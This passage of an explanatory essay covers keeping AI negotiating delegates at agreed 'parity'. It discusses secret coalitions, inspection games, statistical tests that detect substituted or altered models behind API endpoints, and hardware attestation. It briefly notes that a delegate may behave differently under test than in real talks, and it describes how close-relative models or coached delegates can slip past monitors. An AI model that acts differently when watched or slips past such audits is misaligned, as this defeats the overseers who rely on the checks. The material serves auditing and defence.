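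A group that could gain by changing its plan threatens an agreement only if its members would stick to the new plan. Two players who are both defecting in a prisoner's dilemma would do better by agreeing to cooperate, but each would then break that agreement. An agreement is therefore called *coalition-proof* if no group has a change of plan that benefits all its members and is itself safe from deviations by smaller groups within it. Those deviations count only if they pass the same test.

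Sharing the cost of an improvement can create this kind of danger. Suppose there are 100 principals, and in each round each negotiates with a randomly chosen partner. An augmented delegate takes 10 from a baseline delegate, and two augmented delegates split the surplus evenly. Developing the improvement costs 200 a round, however many principals use it. A principal who pays for it alone loses 190 a round, so nobody cheats alone, and parity is a Nash equilibrium without any monitoring.

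Now let *m* principals share the cost. A member gains 10 only when her partner is an outsider, and she has 99 possible partners, so her net gain per negotiation is

10(100 − *m*)/99 − 200/*m*

| Coalition members | Net gain of each member | Loss of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −190.00 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 0.13 | 2.83 |
| 45 | 1.11 | 4.55 |
| 72 | 0.05 | 7.27 |
| 100 | −2.00 | (no outsiders) |

Coalitions of 28 to 72 members are profitable. Smaller ones can't cover the cost of the improvement, and larger ones have too few outsiders to exploit. Members do best when there are 44 or 45 of them, so they have a reason to stop recruiting then. With 45 members, the 55 outsiders lose a total of 250 a round, of which 200 pays for the improvement and only 50 reaches the members.

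The coalition also passes the second part of the test. A member of a coalition of 45 who went back to the baseline would save her share of the cost, about 4.4, but lose 10, because she would no longer beat outsiders and would start losing to her former partners. No smaller group of members would gain by leaving together either. The others can ask for the money first so that no member keeps the software without paying for it.

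### Whether a coalition can keep its secret

A larger coalition is less likely to keep its secret, because any member might reveal it. If each member has a 1% chance of doing so in a given round, and these chances are independent, a coalition of 28 people has a 75% chance of keeping the secret for one round, and a coalition of 45 has a 64% chance. Over five rounds, the larger coalition's chance falls to about 10%.

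Leaks at that rate would deter the coalition if the others responded by ending parity. Suppose that after a leak all 100 principals adopted the improvement and shared its cost, so that each paid 2 a round from then on. A member of the coalition of 45 gains only 1.11 a round while the secret lasts. At a δ of 0.9, a 6% chance of discovery per round is enough to make the scheme unprofitable, and a 1% leak rate per member gives a 36% chance of discovery.

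The 1% is an assumption, however, and estimates from real conspiracies are far lower. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* uses three secrets that eventually came out. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme may have involved about 30,000 people and took roughly six years to emerge. The Tuskegee syphilis experiment involved up to 6,700 people and took 25 years. A scandal over forensic work at the FBI involved up to 500 people and took six years. The implied chance that any one person exposes the secret in a year ranges from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million.

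Even at the highest of these rates, a coalition of 45 would have only about a 1% chance of exposure in a year, so joining would be profitable with one negotiation a year. The break-even exposure rate is about 0.14% per member, well below the assumed 1% but well above the historical estimates.

It's hard to know which is closer to the truth for a coalition of neighbours. The historical estimates count everyone who could have been involved, many of whom may have known very little, which pushes the rate per person down. But they also come only from secrets that got out, which pushes it up. Everyone in the valley's coalition would know what they were paying for, and would live next door to the people they were cheating. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which develops the same kind of model, also counts accidental leaks, such as a document released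 by mistake. The coalition could easily be exposed this way too, for example if a member left an invoice for the shared model where a visitor could see it.

Leaks also depend on incentives. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. The valley's coalition would be quite defectible, because each member gains so little from it. If the households went back to parity after a report, a member of the coalition of 45 who informed on it would lose 1.11 a round, or about 11 in total at a δ of 0.9. The outsiders lose 250 a round, so they could easily offer the informer a reward several times larger than that loss and promise not to punish them.

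A reward could tempt somebody to start a coalition just to expose it, or to accuse an honest neighbour. The households would therefore want evidence, such as a copy of the improved model, before they paid.

### A provider as a coalition

Many households may rent their delegates from the same company. If that company improves its model for all of them, they gain the same advantage as a coalition without agreeing to form one, and perhaps without knowing about the improvement. The people who could expose it are then the company's engineers. If only five of them knew, and each had a 1% chance of talking in a given round, the improvement would stay secret through that round in 95% of cases.

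In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model several AI providers that each instruct a large population of clients. The clients meet at random to play a game, and each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. Shaki and colleagues present the model as a possible future, not a description of current AI products, but they give an existing example of shared control. Advertisers commonly let a platform bid for them in online auctions, and one platform may control the bids of several advertisers who want the same slot.

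The first result is that shared instructions change the possible outcomes of a single round only if some provider serves more than one role in the game. A provider that served only orchard owners would act just as its clients would have acted separately. A provider that serves both owners and growers will sometimes have its clients bargain with each other, and it gains nothing when one of them beats another.

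Suppose a provider serves a share *s* of the valley's households in each role, and augmenting costs 2 for each client. Under the valley's payoff table, its clients gain 10 only against other providers' clients, so augmenting them all raises their average payoff by 10(1 − *s*) − 2, which is positive when *s* is below 80%. A provider with half the valley would therefore augment its clients, while one with 90% would do better for them by staying at the baseline, even without a parity arrangement.

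The dominant provider's restraint leaves its clients open to exploitation. Shaki and colleagues analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which one provider has 90% of the clients and the other has 10%. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate, the small one tells its clients to defect, and the small one's clients do much better on average. With the valley's numbers, the small provider's clients would get 57 each and the large provider's clients 49. Shaki and colleagues also show that size can be an advantage in other games. In one, a middle-sized provider does best, as the coalition of 45 did when the members had to share a fixed cost.

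Providers that deal with each other repeatedly could in principle keep parity among themselves. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can come as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, with at most a small incentive to cheat. But cheating is hard to attribute, because the providers can see that some clients are behaving oddly but not who instructed them.

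In the proof, the providers take turns under review. The provider under review orders all its clients to make a conspicuous test move at random moments that only it knows. If another provider is cheating, some of that cheating will coincide with a test, and the combined effect will be larger than the provider under review could have caused alone. This clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next one. If a provider is not cleared and odd results appear more often than its tests should produce, the others punish it for a set time.

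This works because each provider learns exactly how often clients take each action, and because everyone knows each provider's share of the clients. Bargaining would give providers much less information. A stronger delegate makes the same kinds of offers as a weaker one, only better chosen, so providers would have to infer from the deals that a delegate had been strengthened. Punishing a provider would also hurt its clients, such as a grower who briefed her delegate honestly and never learned that the provider had improved it.

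## Inspections and penalties

Retaliation offers little protection when augmentation is cheap, or when the households settle the reservoir's objective only once. They could instead appoint an inspector who may examine any delegate, and require each household to leave a deposit that it loses if its delegate fails inspection. Game theorists have studied such arrangements since the 1960s. The original motive, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015), was to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) applies the theory to nuclear safeguards, which are meant to deter violations "by the risk of early detection".

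### Why neither constant inspection nor none is stable

In the earlier example, the orchard owner gains 8 by secretly augmenting her delegate (*g* = 10 and *k* = 2). Suppose now that her deposit is 40 and that an inspector, acting for the vegetable grower, can check her delegate at a cost of 1. For the moment, the check is always right. If it reveals augmentation, the deposit repays the 10 that the grower lost, and the rest goes to charity. The table shows how each side does compared with an honest negotiation without a check. The owner's payoff comes first:

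| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner keeps to the baseline** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Owner augments** | −32, −1 | 8, −10 |

If the inspector always checks, the owner stays honest. The inspector then loses 1 by checking and gains nothing, so it would do better to stop. But once the checks stop, the owner gains by augmenting, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. So whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better by changing.

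The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides are unpredictable. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, the owner gains 8 − 40*q* on average by augmenting, so she is indifferent between cheating and honesty when *q* is 20%. If she augments with probability *p*, the inspector loses 1 by checking and 10*p* on average by not checking, so the inspector is indifferent when *p* is 10%. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. With many households, the 10% could also be the share that cheat.

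### Why a larger penalty may not reduce cheating

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the deposit to 80 halves the inspection rate to 10%, because that rate now makes the owner indifferent between cheating and complying. The inspector still compares 1 with 10*p*, so the owner still cheats 10% of the time.

The political scientist George Tsebelis proved this in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) for a general game between the police and drivers who may speed. A higher fine can reduce speeding at first, but the police then patrol less and speeding returns to its old level. Rewarding honesty doesn't reduce cheating either. If the valley paid every honest household a bonus of 2, the inspection rate would fall from 20% to 15%, and a tenth of the households would still cheat. Cheaper inspections would reduce cheating because they change the inspector's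 payoffs. If a check cost 0.5, cheating would fall to 5%.

This conflicts with a well-known 1968 argument by the economist Gary Becker. According to Dominic Spengler of the University of York, Becker showed that the best deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection. Tsebelis objected that such calculations treat the chance of being caught as independent of people's behaviour, like the chance of rain, although the police respond to how many people speed. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that this criticism still held after the many commentaries on it.

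The result depends on who gets the money. In the example, a larger deposit benefits only a charity. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which the inspector keeps the fine. A larger fine then makes inspections more rewarding, so violations fall. If the valley's inspector kept the whole deposit, the owner would cheat 2.5% of the time with a deposit of 40 and 1.25% of the time with a deposit of 80. In the same model, halving the chance that an inspection uncovers a violation doubles the violation rate.

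### Announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it

So far the inspector has decided each time whether a check is worthwhile. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. Suppose the valley's inspector commits to checking 21% of the time. With a deposit of 40, the owner would lose 0.4 on average by augmenting, so she stays honest. The inspector's average cost falls from 1 to 0.21. A larger deposit is also useful again, since a deposit of 80 means the inspector has to check only about 11% of the time.

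The inspection rate is almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but the owner now complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains why she complies even at exactly 20%, where she would do equally well by cheating. If she cheated at that rate, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make honesty strictly better for her. A household can't lead in the same way, because it can hardly announce that it intends to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore describes leadership as a natural idea for inspectors.

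The inspector will be tempted to break the promise to keep inspecting, because each check is a waste of money if everyone is honest. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's model of one inspector with a limited budget overseeing a large population, the inspector's most profitable level of spending falls as violations become rarer. An inspector who followed that incentive would gradually stop inspecting, and cheating would return.

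Von Stengel suggests a roulette wheel, or some other random device whose odds the other side can verify. The valley's households could submit their delegates, and somebody could then draw numbered balls in the village hall to decide which to inspect. The draw has to come after the delegates are final, because otherwise any household whose number wasn't drawn could cheat safely.

### When the number of inspections is fixed

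The households may prefer to buy a fixed number of inspections, which is easier to budget for but is a weaker deterrent. Von Stengel studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections, and the game ends when an inspection uncovers a violation.

Suppose the valley can inspect the orchard owner only once in three seasons. With a deposit of 40, she gains 8 if she cheats undetected and loses 32, four times as much, if the inspector catches her. Von Stengel's formula then gives a probability of 1/7 for using the inspection in the first season, 1/7 in the second and 5/7 in the third. The inspector usually saves the inspection for the last season because it continues to deter the owner while it remains unused.

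If the inspector commits to this schedule, the owner stays honest until the inspection is used and cheats in every season after that. The chance that the inspection will be used before the third season is 29%. Doubling the deposit lowers this only to 17%.

Conveniently, the schedule doesn't depend on how often the owner has already cheated undetected or how often she plans to, neither of which the inspector can know. Von Stengel proves that in games of this kind, this independence requires a penalty proportional to what the owner would have gained from each violation.

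He also mentions the possibility of fixing the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number. The valley could hold a new draw every season, with the same odds even for a household the inspector has just examined. No household could then be sure it was safe from inspection, but the households would have to accept that some seasons cost more than others.

### How large the penalty has to be

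Real checks make mistakes, so the calculation needs a few more quantities. Let *a* be the probability of an inspection and *F* the penalty for failing it. The detection rate *d* is the share of augmented delegates that fail, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of honest ones that do. These rates depend on whether the inspector tests the delegate's behaviour, verifies which software is running or studies the agreements it reaches. Compared with an honest negotiation without inspections, a household can expect:

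- if it keeps to the baseline: −*afF*
- if it augments: *g* − *k* − *adF*

Cheating doesn't pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives the deterrence condition:

*a*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g* − *k*

False alarms weaken the deterrent because an honest household risks the penalty too. If *d* and *f* were equal, honest and dishonest households would be equally likely to be penalized, so even an enormous penalty would give nobody a reason to be honest.

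Suppose the inspector examines 10% of delegates, detects 90% of the augmented ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Since *g* − *k* is 8, the penalty must be at least 8 / (0.1 × 0.89), or about 90. That is more than the owner's whole share of the surplus in an honest negotiation, which is 50. If the households cap the penalty at 50, the inspector has to examine at least 18% of delegates.

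Inspecting before an agreement takes effect helps a little. If the inspector replaces a flagged delegate with an ordinary one and the talks resume, the cheat loses the extra 10 and also incurs the penalty. At a 10% inspection rate, this lowers the necessary penalty from 90 to about 80.

The inspector can usually catch more cheats by applying a stricter standard, but this also causes more false alarms. For example, a check that detects 99% of augmented delegates and flags 10% of honest ones has the same *d* − *f* as the check above, 0.89. The two checks therefore deter equally well, but the stricter one punishes ten times as many honest households.

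In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada analyse this choice for an inspector who announces the test procedure in advance. In their equilibrium, the inspector accepts just enough false alarms to remove the incentive to cheat. They also argue that if the timing of detection doesn't matter, the inspector need not raise an alarm before the last stage, when there is the most evidence. For the valley, this favours ruling on Sunday night rather than Saturday morning, unless the inspector wants to replace a suspected delegate during the talks.

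False alarms also reduce the value of parity. When the penalty is just large enough to deter cheating, an honest household's expected loss per negotiation is *f*(*g* − *k*)/(*d* − *f*), whatever the mix of inspections and penalties. This loss is 0.09 when the false-alarm rate is 1% and 1 when the rate is 10%. Parity saves each side 2 by making augmentation unnecessary, so if the penalties leave the valley, a false-alarm rate of 18% cancels this saving.

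### What a flag means

A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate sounds like strong evidence against anyone who fails it. How strong it is depends on how many delegates are augmented in the first place. Among 10,000 inspected delegates, the numbers would be:

| Augmented delegates | Augmented and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of flagged delegates that are augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
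| 500 (5%) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A flag becomes weaker evidence of cheating as the deterrent becomes more effective. If the inspection rate and penalty satisfy the deterrence condition, nobody should cheat and every flag should be false. With 300 households, an 18% inspection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about one honest household would lose its deposit every two seasons.

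The inspector and the neighbours can both work this out, and the neighbours will want to let the unlucky household off. But pardoning everyone because flags are false would make cheating worthwhile, as it would for the firms in Green and Porter's model. To keep the deterrent, the households have to bind themselves to penalties in advance, just as the inspector has to be bound to inspect.

That is hard to defend as just. Few people would accept a fine on evidence that is more likely to be wrong than right, and here the evidence is almost certainly wrong. The households could make the forfeit more acceptable by treating it as a known risk of taking part, without accusing anyone. They could also divide the money equally among themselves, so that false alarms cost the average household nothing. Insurance would be a mistake, though, because an insurer that couldn't tell cheats from honest households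 would have to compensate both, and cheats would then have little to fear from an inspection.

A better remedy is to check every flagged delegate a second time, independently, and impose the penalty only if it fails both checks. The combined detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. With the penalty still at 50, the inspector would have to examine 20% of delegates instead of 18%, and an honest household would lose its deposit about once in 170 seasons. Even if only 1% of all delegates were augmented, about 99% of those that failed both checks would be augmented.

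These figures are correct only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If a delegate wrongly fails the first check because its household has unusual wishes, it may well fail the second for the same reason. The second check should therefore use a different method and preferably different people.

### What a household can forfeit

A penalty of 50 would cancel the orchard owner's gain from an honest negotiation and leave her with only her fallback. A larger penalty would leave a falsely flagged household worse off than if it had never joined the talks, so 50 is a natural limit if the households take part voluntarily.

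The poorer households' wealth may cap the penalty at a lower amount. A household with a prosperous orchard can easily deposit 50 before the talks, but a family that lives off its vegetables may not be able to. The households adopted parity so that money wouldn't decide the outcome, and a deposit only the rich could afford would defeat that purpose. They could instead deduct the penalty from what a flagged household would have gained from the agreement, so that nobody has to pay in advance.

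In Kolokoltsov and Yang's model, the fine is proportional to the illegal gain. A fixed fine that deters a small improvement may be far too small to deter a large one, and a proportional fine avoids this problem. But the inspector then has to estimate the gain from the improvement, which is difficult when ordinary results vary so much.

A penalty of 50 is also far too small for a settlement that lasts for decades. With these detection and false-alarm rates, it can deter a gain of at most 44.5, even if the inspector examines every delegate, and cheating on such a settlement gained the owner 98 in the earlier example. The households would have to make the loss of later seasons part of the penalty. The owner's honest share of all the seasons is worth 500 at a discount factor of 0.9, and if she lost all of it after a failed inspection, an inspection rate of 22% would be enough. A false alarm would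 then be ruinous, so the households would have more reason to insist on a second check.

### Who inspects and who pays

At a rate of 18%, the inspector examines 54 of the 300 delegates each season. If parity saves every household 2, as in the example, the inspections are worthwhile as long as each one costs less than about 11. The households should probably pay for several seasons in advance. If they voted on the budget every year, they would see no cheating, conclude that they didn't need an inspector, and cut funding for the inspections that had deterred it.

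The inspector must also decide whether to examine a few delegates thoroughly or many superficially. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort over both if it has diminishing returns, and concentrate it on one, chosen at random, if it has increasing returns. A check that needs days of work before it reveals anything is therefore better done thoroughly on a few delegates.

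An inspector who keeps the penalties has as strong a motive to invent cheats as to look for them. A fabricated flag would bring in 50, while the orchard owner gains only 8 by augmenting her delegate. An inspector on a fixed salary has no reason to invent cheats, but little reason to work hard. The households could secretly include some delegates they had augmented themselves and some honest ones with odd briefs, then pay the inspector a bonus for each of these test cases judged correctly.

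Bribery is harder to deal with. A household facing a penalty of 50 would gain by paying any smaller sum to have the flag removed, and raising the penalty makes larger bribes worthwhile. If flagged households could generally avoid the penalty with a bribe of 25, the effective penalty would be halved, and the inspector would have to examine 36% of delegates to deter cheating. Spengler's version of the inspection game includes corruption for similar reasons. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also mention models of companies with a third player, who makes sure that both the inspector and the people being inspected serve the company's interests. In the valley, a second inspector could re-examine a random sample of the delegates that the first had passed.

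Letting one of the households do the inspecting would be a mistake. The grower would have no reason to look closely at her own delegate. If she examined the orchard owner's, she would learn the owner's fallback and priorities, which might be worth more to her than catching a cheat. She could also raise a false alarm to get a rival's delegate removed at a critical moment. Even mutual inspection, in which each household examines another's delegate, would spread private information around the valley.

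A company that supplies delegates has better access to them and more expertise than anyone else, so it could probably inspect them cheaply. But it would lose customers by reporting its own clients and might gain some by reporting its competitors' clients. It may also have strengthened its clients' delegates itself, which it would be very unlikely to report. The company could still provide records and technical help, as long as the public draw decided which delegates to inspect and somebody with no stake in the talks judged the results.

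## Testing a delegate's behaviour from outside

In the simplest kind of inspection, the inspector can only send messages to the orchard owner's delegate and read its replies, with no access to the owner's computer.

Most research on such tests aims to catch companies that sell access to one language model but secretly use a cheaper one. Customers reach the model through an *endpoint*, an online address that receives messages and returns replies, so they can't see which model wrote the replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. At two of them, replies sold as GPT-5's looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The orchard owner would be hiding a better model instead of a worse one, but the inspector can compare replies in the same way.

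### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the problem in the form later work has used. The inspector needs a *reference model*, a genuine copy of the agreed model. If the developer has published the weights, the inspector can run this copy locally. If the model is closed, the developer's official service can act as the reference. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's service this way for nine models.

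The null hypothesis, which the inspector accepts unless the evidence contradicts it, is that the delegate gives the same replies as the reference model with the same probabilities:

Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) for every message *x* and reply *y*

Here Q describes the delegate and P the reference model. A language model usually words its reply differently each time, so one pair of replies proves little. The inspector collects many replies from both models and checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

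Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the samples is then:

average similarity within the delegate's replies + average similarity within the reference's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

If one model wrote both samples, replies are as similar across the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large the distance could be by chance, the inspector can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the inspector rejects the hypothesis that one model wrote both samples. An honest delegate should fail this test about 5% of the time.

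With 25 messages and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had watermarked a model's text or *quantised* the model, which means rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run. It always detected the substitution of a completely different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected some close relatives about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

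### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that needs only one reply to each message from the model under suspicion. In the valley it would work like this:

1. The inspector chooses 100 ordinary messages and sends each one to the delegate once. The reference model answers each message 100 times.
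2. A program scores every reply. For each token, it finds the token's position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of these positions. A reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and unlikely words raise the score.
3. For each message, the program works out where the delegate's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If *L* of them are lower and *E* are equal, the delegate's rank is *r* = (*L* + *UE*)/100, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
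4. The program checks whether the delegate's 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the delegate runs on the agreed model, its reply comes from the same source as the other 100, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in their order. A rank between 0 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.5 and 0.6. This is true for every message, so the inspector can pool ranks from 100 messages on different subjects. If another model wrote the replies, the ranks tend to bunch together, for example near 1 if that model often uses words the reference model would rarely choose.

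The program measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of messages and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest rank. With 100 messages, perfectly even ranks would be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The inspector rejects the null hypothesis if ω² is larger than 95% of the values that an honest delegate would produce.

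A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues averaged their test's power over every proportion of substitute replies, from none to all. On this scale, a perfect test scores almost 1 and one that flags 5% of endpoints at random scores 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits per weight, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for the milder 8-bit version. It outperformed two rival tests when the substitute was a completely different model. It also began to detect fine-tuning during the first pass through 500 training examples, so it would probably detect a delegate that had practised bargaining tens of thousands of times.

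The highest scores, 0.86 to 0.90, were for models with hidden instructions meant to remove their safeguards. In the valley, that sensitivity could help detect hidden instructions, but it could also flag honest delegates, because they all have instructions that the reference model lacks.

### When honest services differ

Even trivial differences can cause a false alarm. One service that Zhu, Ye and colleagues tested left out the space at the start of each reply. The character-matching test flagged the service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers restored the space.

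Honest providers also run the same model with different amounts of randomness, different penalties for repetition, or their own default instructions. The null hypothesis should therefore be a *composite null*, which covers a family of legitimate behaviours. Gao and colleagues used a small family in their commercial audit, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a 16-bit version. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended the family to between 16 and 19 configurations.

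Their method relies on *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agreed model gives to a token. For each reply, a program compares the actual surprisal of each token, *s*, with the amount the model would produce on average at that point, *H*. If σ² is the variance of the surprisal, the reply's score is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

Ordinary differences in settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together. The program allows for this by choosing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at which the scores balance out around zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to produce some such replies at any temperature. The researchers ran the genuine model in every legitimate configuration and set a limit on the count that none would exceed more than 5% of the time. For 200 replies, the limit was between five and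 eight.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as plain and honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short test of their settings. All 26 passed, in the sense that none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed genuine replies with those of other models. These are the chances of detecting a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary requests:

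| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and type of request, the chance of detecting 10% substitution was at least 69%. This helps the valley if the orchard owner saves money by using a stronger model only for her most important offers. But the last row shows that a model closely related to the agreed one can be almost impossible to detect, and successive versions of one model may well bargain differently.

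Mei and colleagues also found that a family of honest behaviours can be too narrow or too wide. Leaving out the repetition penalties raised the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint to 27%. When they adapted the two older tests to the full family, neither could detect 10% substitution.

### Why delegates are harder to test

These tests would already be quite useful if delegates had no private instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap, which matches replies to a database of known models, on endpoints whose models they knew. It missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At those error rates, and with a penalty of 50, the valley's inspector could deter cheating by examining about 17% of delegates. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5% of honest endpoints, so the inspector would need to examine about 21%.

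But a delegate has to carry its principal's wishes, and these change its replies. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts (standing instructions) to otherwise identical models, the character-matching test wrongly flagged 67% of them and the rank-based test 53%. Mei and colleagues' test, API-TAIL, does no better. It flagged one endpoint outside the 26, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. With a 67% false-alarm rate, the inspector would have to examine almost half the valley even if the test never missed a cheat, and nearly a hundred honest households would lose their deposits each season.

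Wang and colleagues ignore a model's wording and look at choices that its instructions shouldn't affect. They give the model a neutral task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well. Each model tends to choose differently. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models, including some fine-tuned from the same original. Adding system prompts caused false alarms just 7% of the time, although they tried this on only five models. A brief about fruit trees is unlikely to change whether a delegate prefers Gmail or Outlook. For the same reason, the test probably wouldn't detect that a household had coached its delegate to bargain harder.

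*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents that identified the underlying model with over 95% average accuracy across 24 models. The paper presents such results as behavioural evidence, not as proof of which software is running. Such proof would require access to the computation itself.

To detect coaching, the inspector has to allow for every honest brief. The null hypothesis becomes that there is some permitted brief *b* for which

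Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*, *b*)

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) treat harmless rewordings of a question in a similar way. They measure the distance from each legitimate variant and reject the null hypothesis only if the nearest is too far away.

When delegates have personal briefs, a coached delegate may behave much like an honest one with a different brief. Suppose the inspector offers each delegate an even split and records how often it accepts. The agreed model might accept between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the household's fallback and stubbornness. With the orchard owner's honest brief, it would accept 60% of the time, and coaching reduces this to 35%. But another household's honest brief could also produce 35%, so the inspector has no grounds to flag her. Asking more questions would help, because a single honest brief would have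 to account for all the answers.

The inspector could instead load the orchard owner's brief into the reference model. That would leave only one honest behaviour to compare with, but the inspector would learn her private information, and any coaching in the brief would affect both models equally, so the comparison would not reveal it. It would be better for the inspector to fill in the valley's standard form for an invented household and give it to both the delegate and the reference model. Differences in the households' wishes would then not affect the comparison, but anything the orchard owner had added outside the form would remain in her delegate.

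Hidden instructions can also make an agent recognisable from its conversations. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a program to identify which of six models an agent used, with 98% accuracy, from a few turns of conversation about topics such as customer support and negotiation. They then trained another program to judge whether two conversations came from agents with the same model and the same hidden instructions. Given one matching pair and one non-matching pair, it rated the matching pair as more likely to match 77% of the time, or 94% with 50 conversations from each agent.

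The valley's inspector might use this to look for a coalition that shares a secret playbook. But 300 households make 44,850 pairs, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly link about 450 pairs.

### Testing strength instead of identity

A delegate can fail an identity test without being any better at bargaining. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding task, the distance between their replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. A household that kept an older, weaker model would also fail the test, even though its choice harmed only itself.

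In a strength test, the inspector has the delegate play a set of standard negotiations and compares its average share of the surplus with the agreed model's share in the same role. The null hypothesis is that the delegate's true average is no higher. The inspector doesn't need to know how the delegate was strengthened, so the same test could detect a better model, coaching or extra computation. A delegate that only words its offers differently, without earning more, would pass.

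Testing is difficult mainly because results vary widely from one negotiation to the next. With a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, as in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the inspector would need about 220 negotiations to have a 90% chance of detecting a 7-point advantage, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Keeping the conditions constant would reduce the variation. If the standard deviation were 15 points, about 60 negotiations would be enough.

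The choice of negotiations matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that one reseller appeared to be using in its place. They scored 45% and 43% on difficult science questions, but 14% and 3% on competition mathematics. These are exams, but a simple haggle over one price could similarly hide a difference in bargaining skill. A delegate trained for the valley might also be no better than usual at selling a used car. The standard negotiations should therefore involve water schedules. They should also include several kinds of opponent, because the trained buyer did badly against a stubborn one.

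A delegate may also behave differently in a test than in the real talks, which limits both strength tests and identity tests.

The valley could use an identity test and then a strength test as the two checks before a penalty. This would work well against a replaced model, and it would spare households whose delegates are unusual but no stronger. It would work less well against opponent simulation, where the agreed model still writes every draft, so the delegate might pass the identity test. To catch opponent simulation, the inspector would have to give some randomly chosen delegates a strength test first, then confirm any flag with a second strength test against different opponents.

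## Proving which delegate is running

An inspector who can only question a delegate has to guess which model is producing its replies. The households could instead require each delegate to supply evidence of what it is running. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program it has loaded, an inspector can rerun the model and compare the results, or the computer running the model can produce a mathematical proof that the replies came from it. All three methods can check the messages a delegate sends in the real talks, so a delegate gains nothing by behaving well only during tests.

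### Hardware attestation

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running. Phones use such environments to guard passwords and biometric data, and cloud companies rent them out. In the valley, attestation would work like this:

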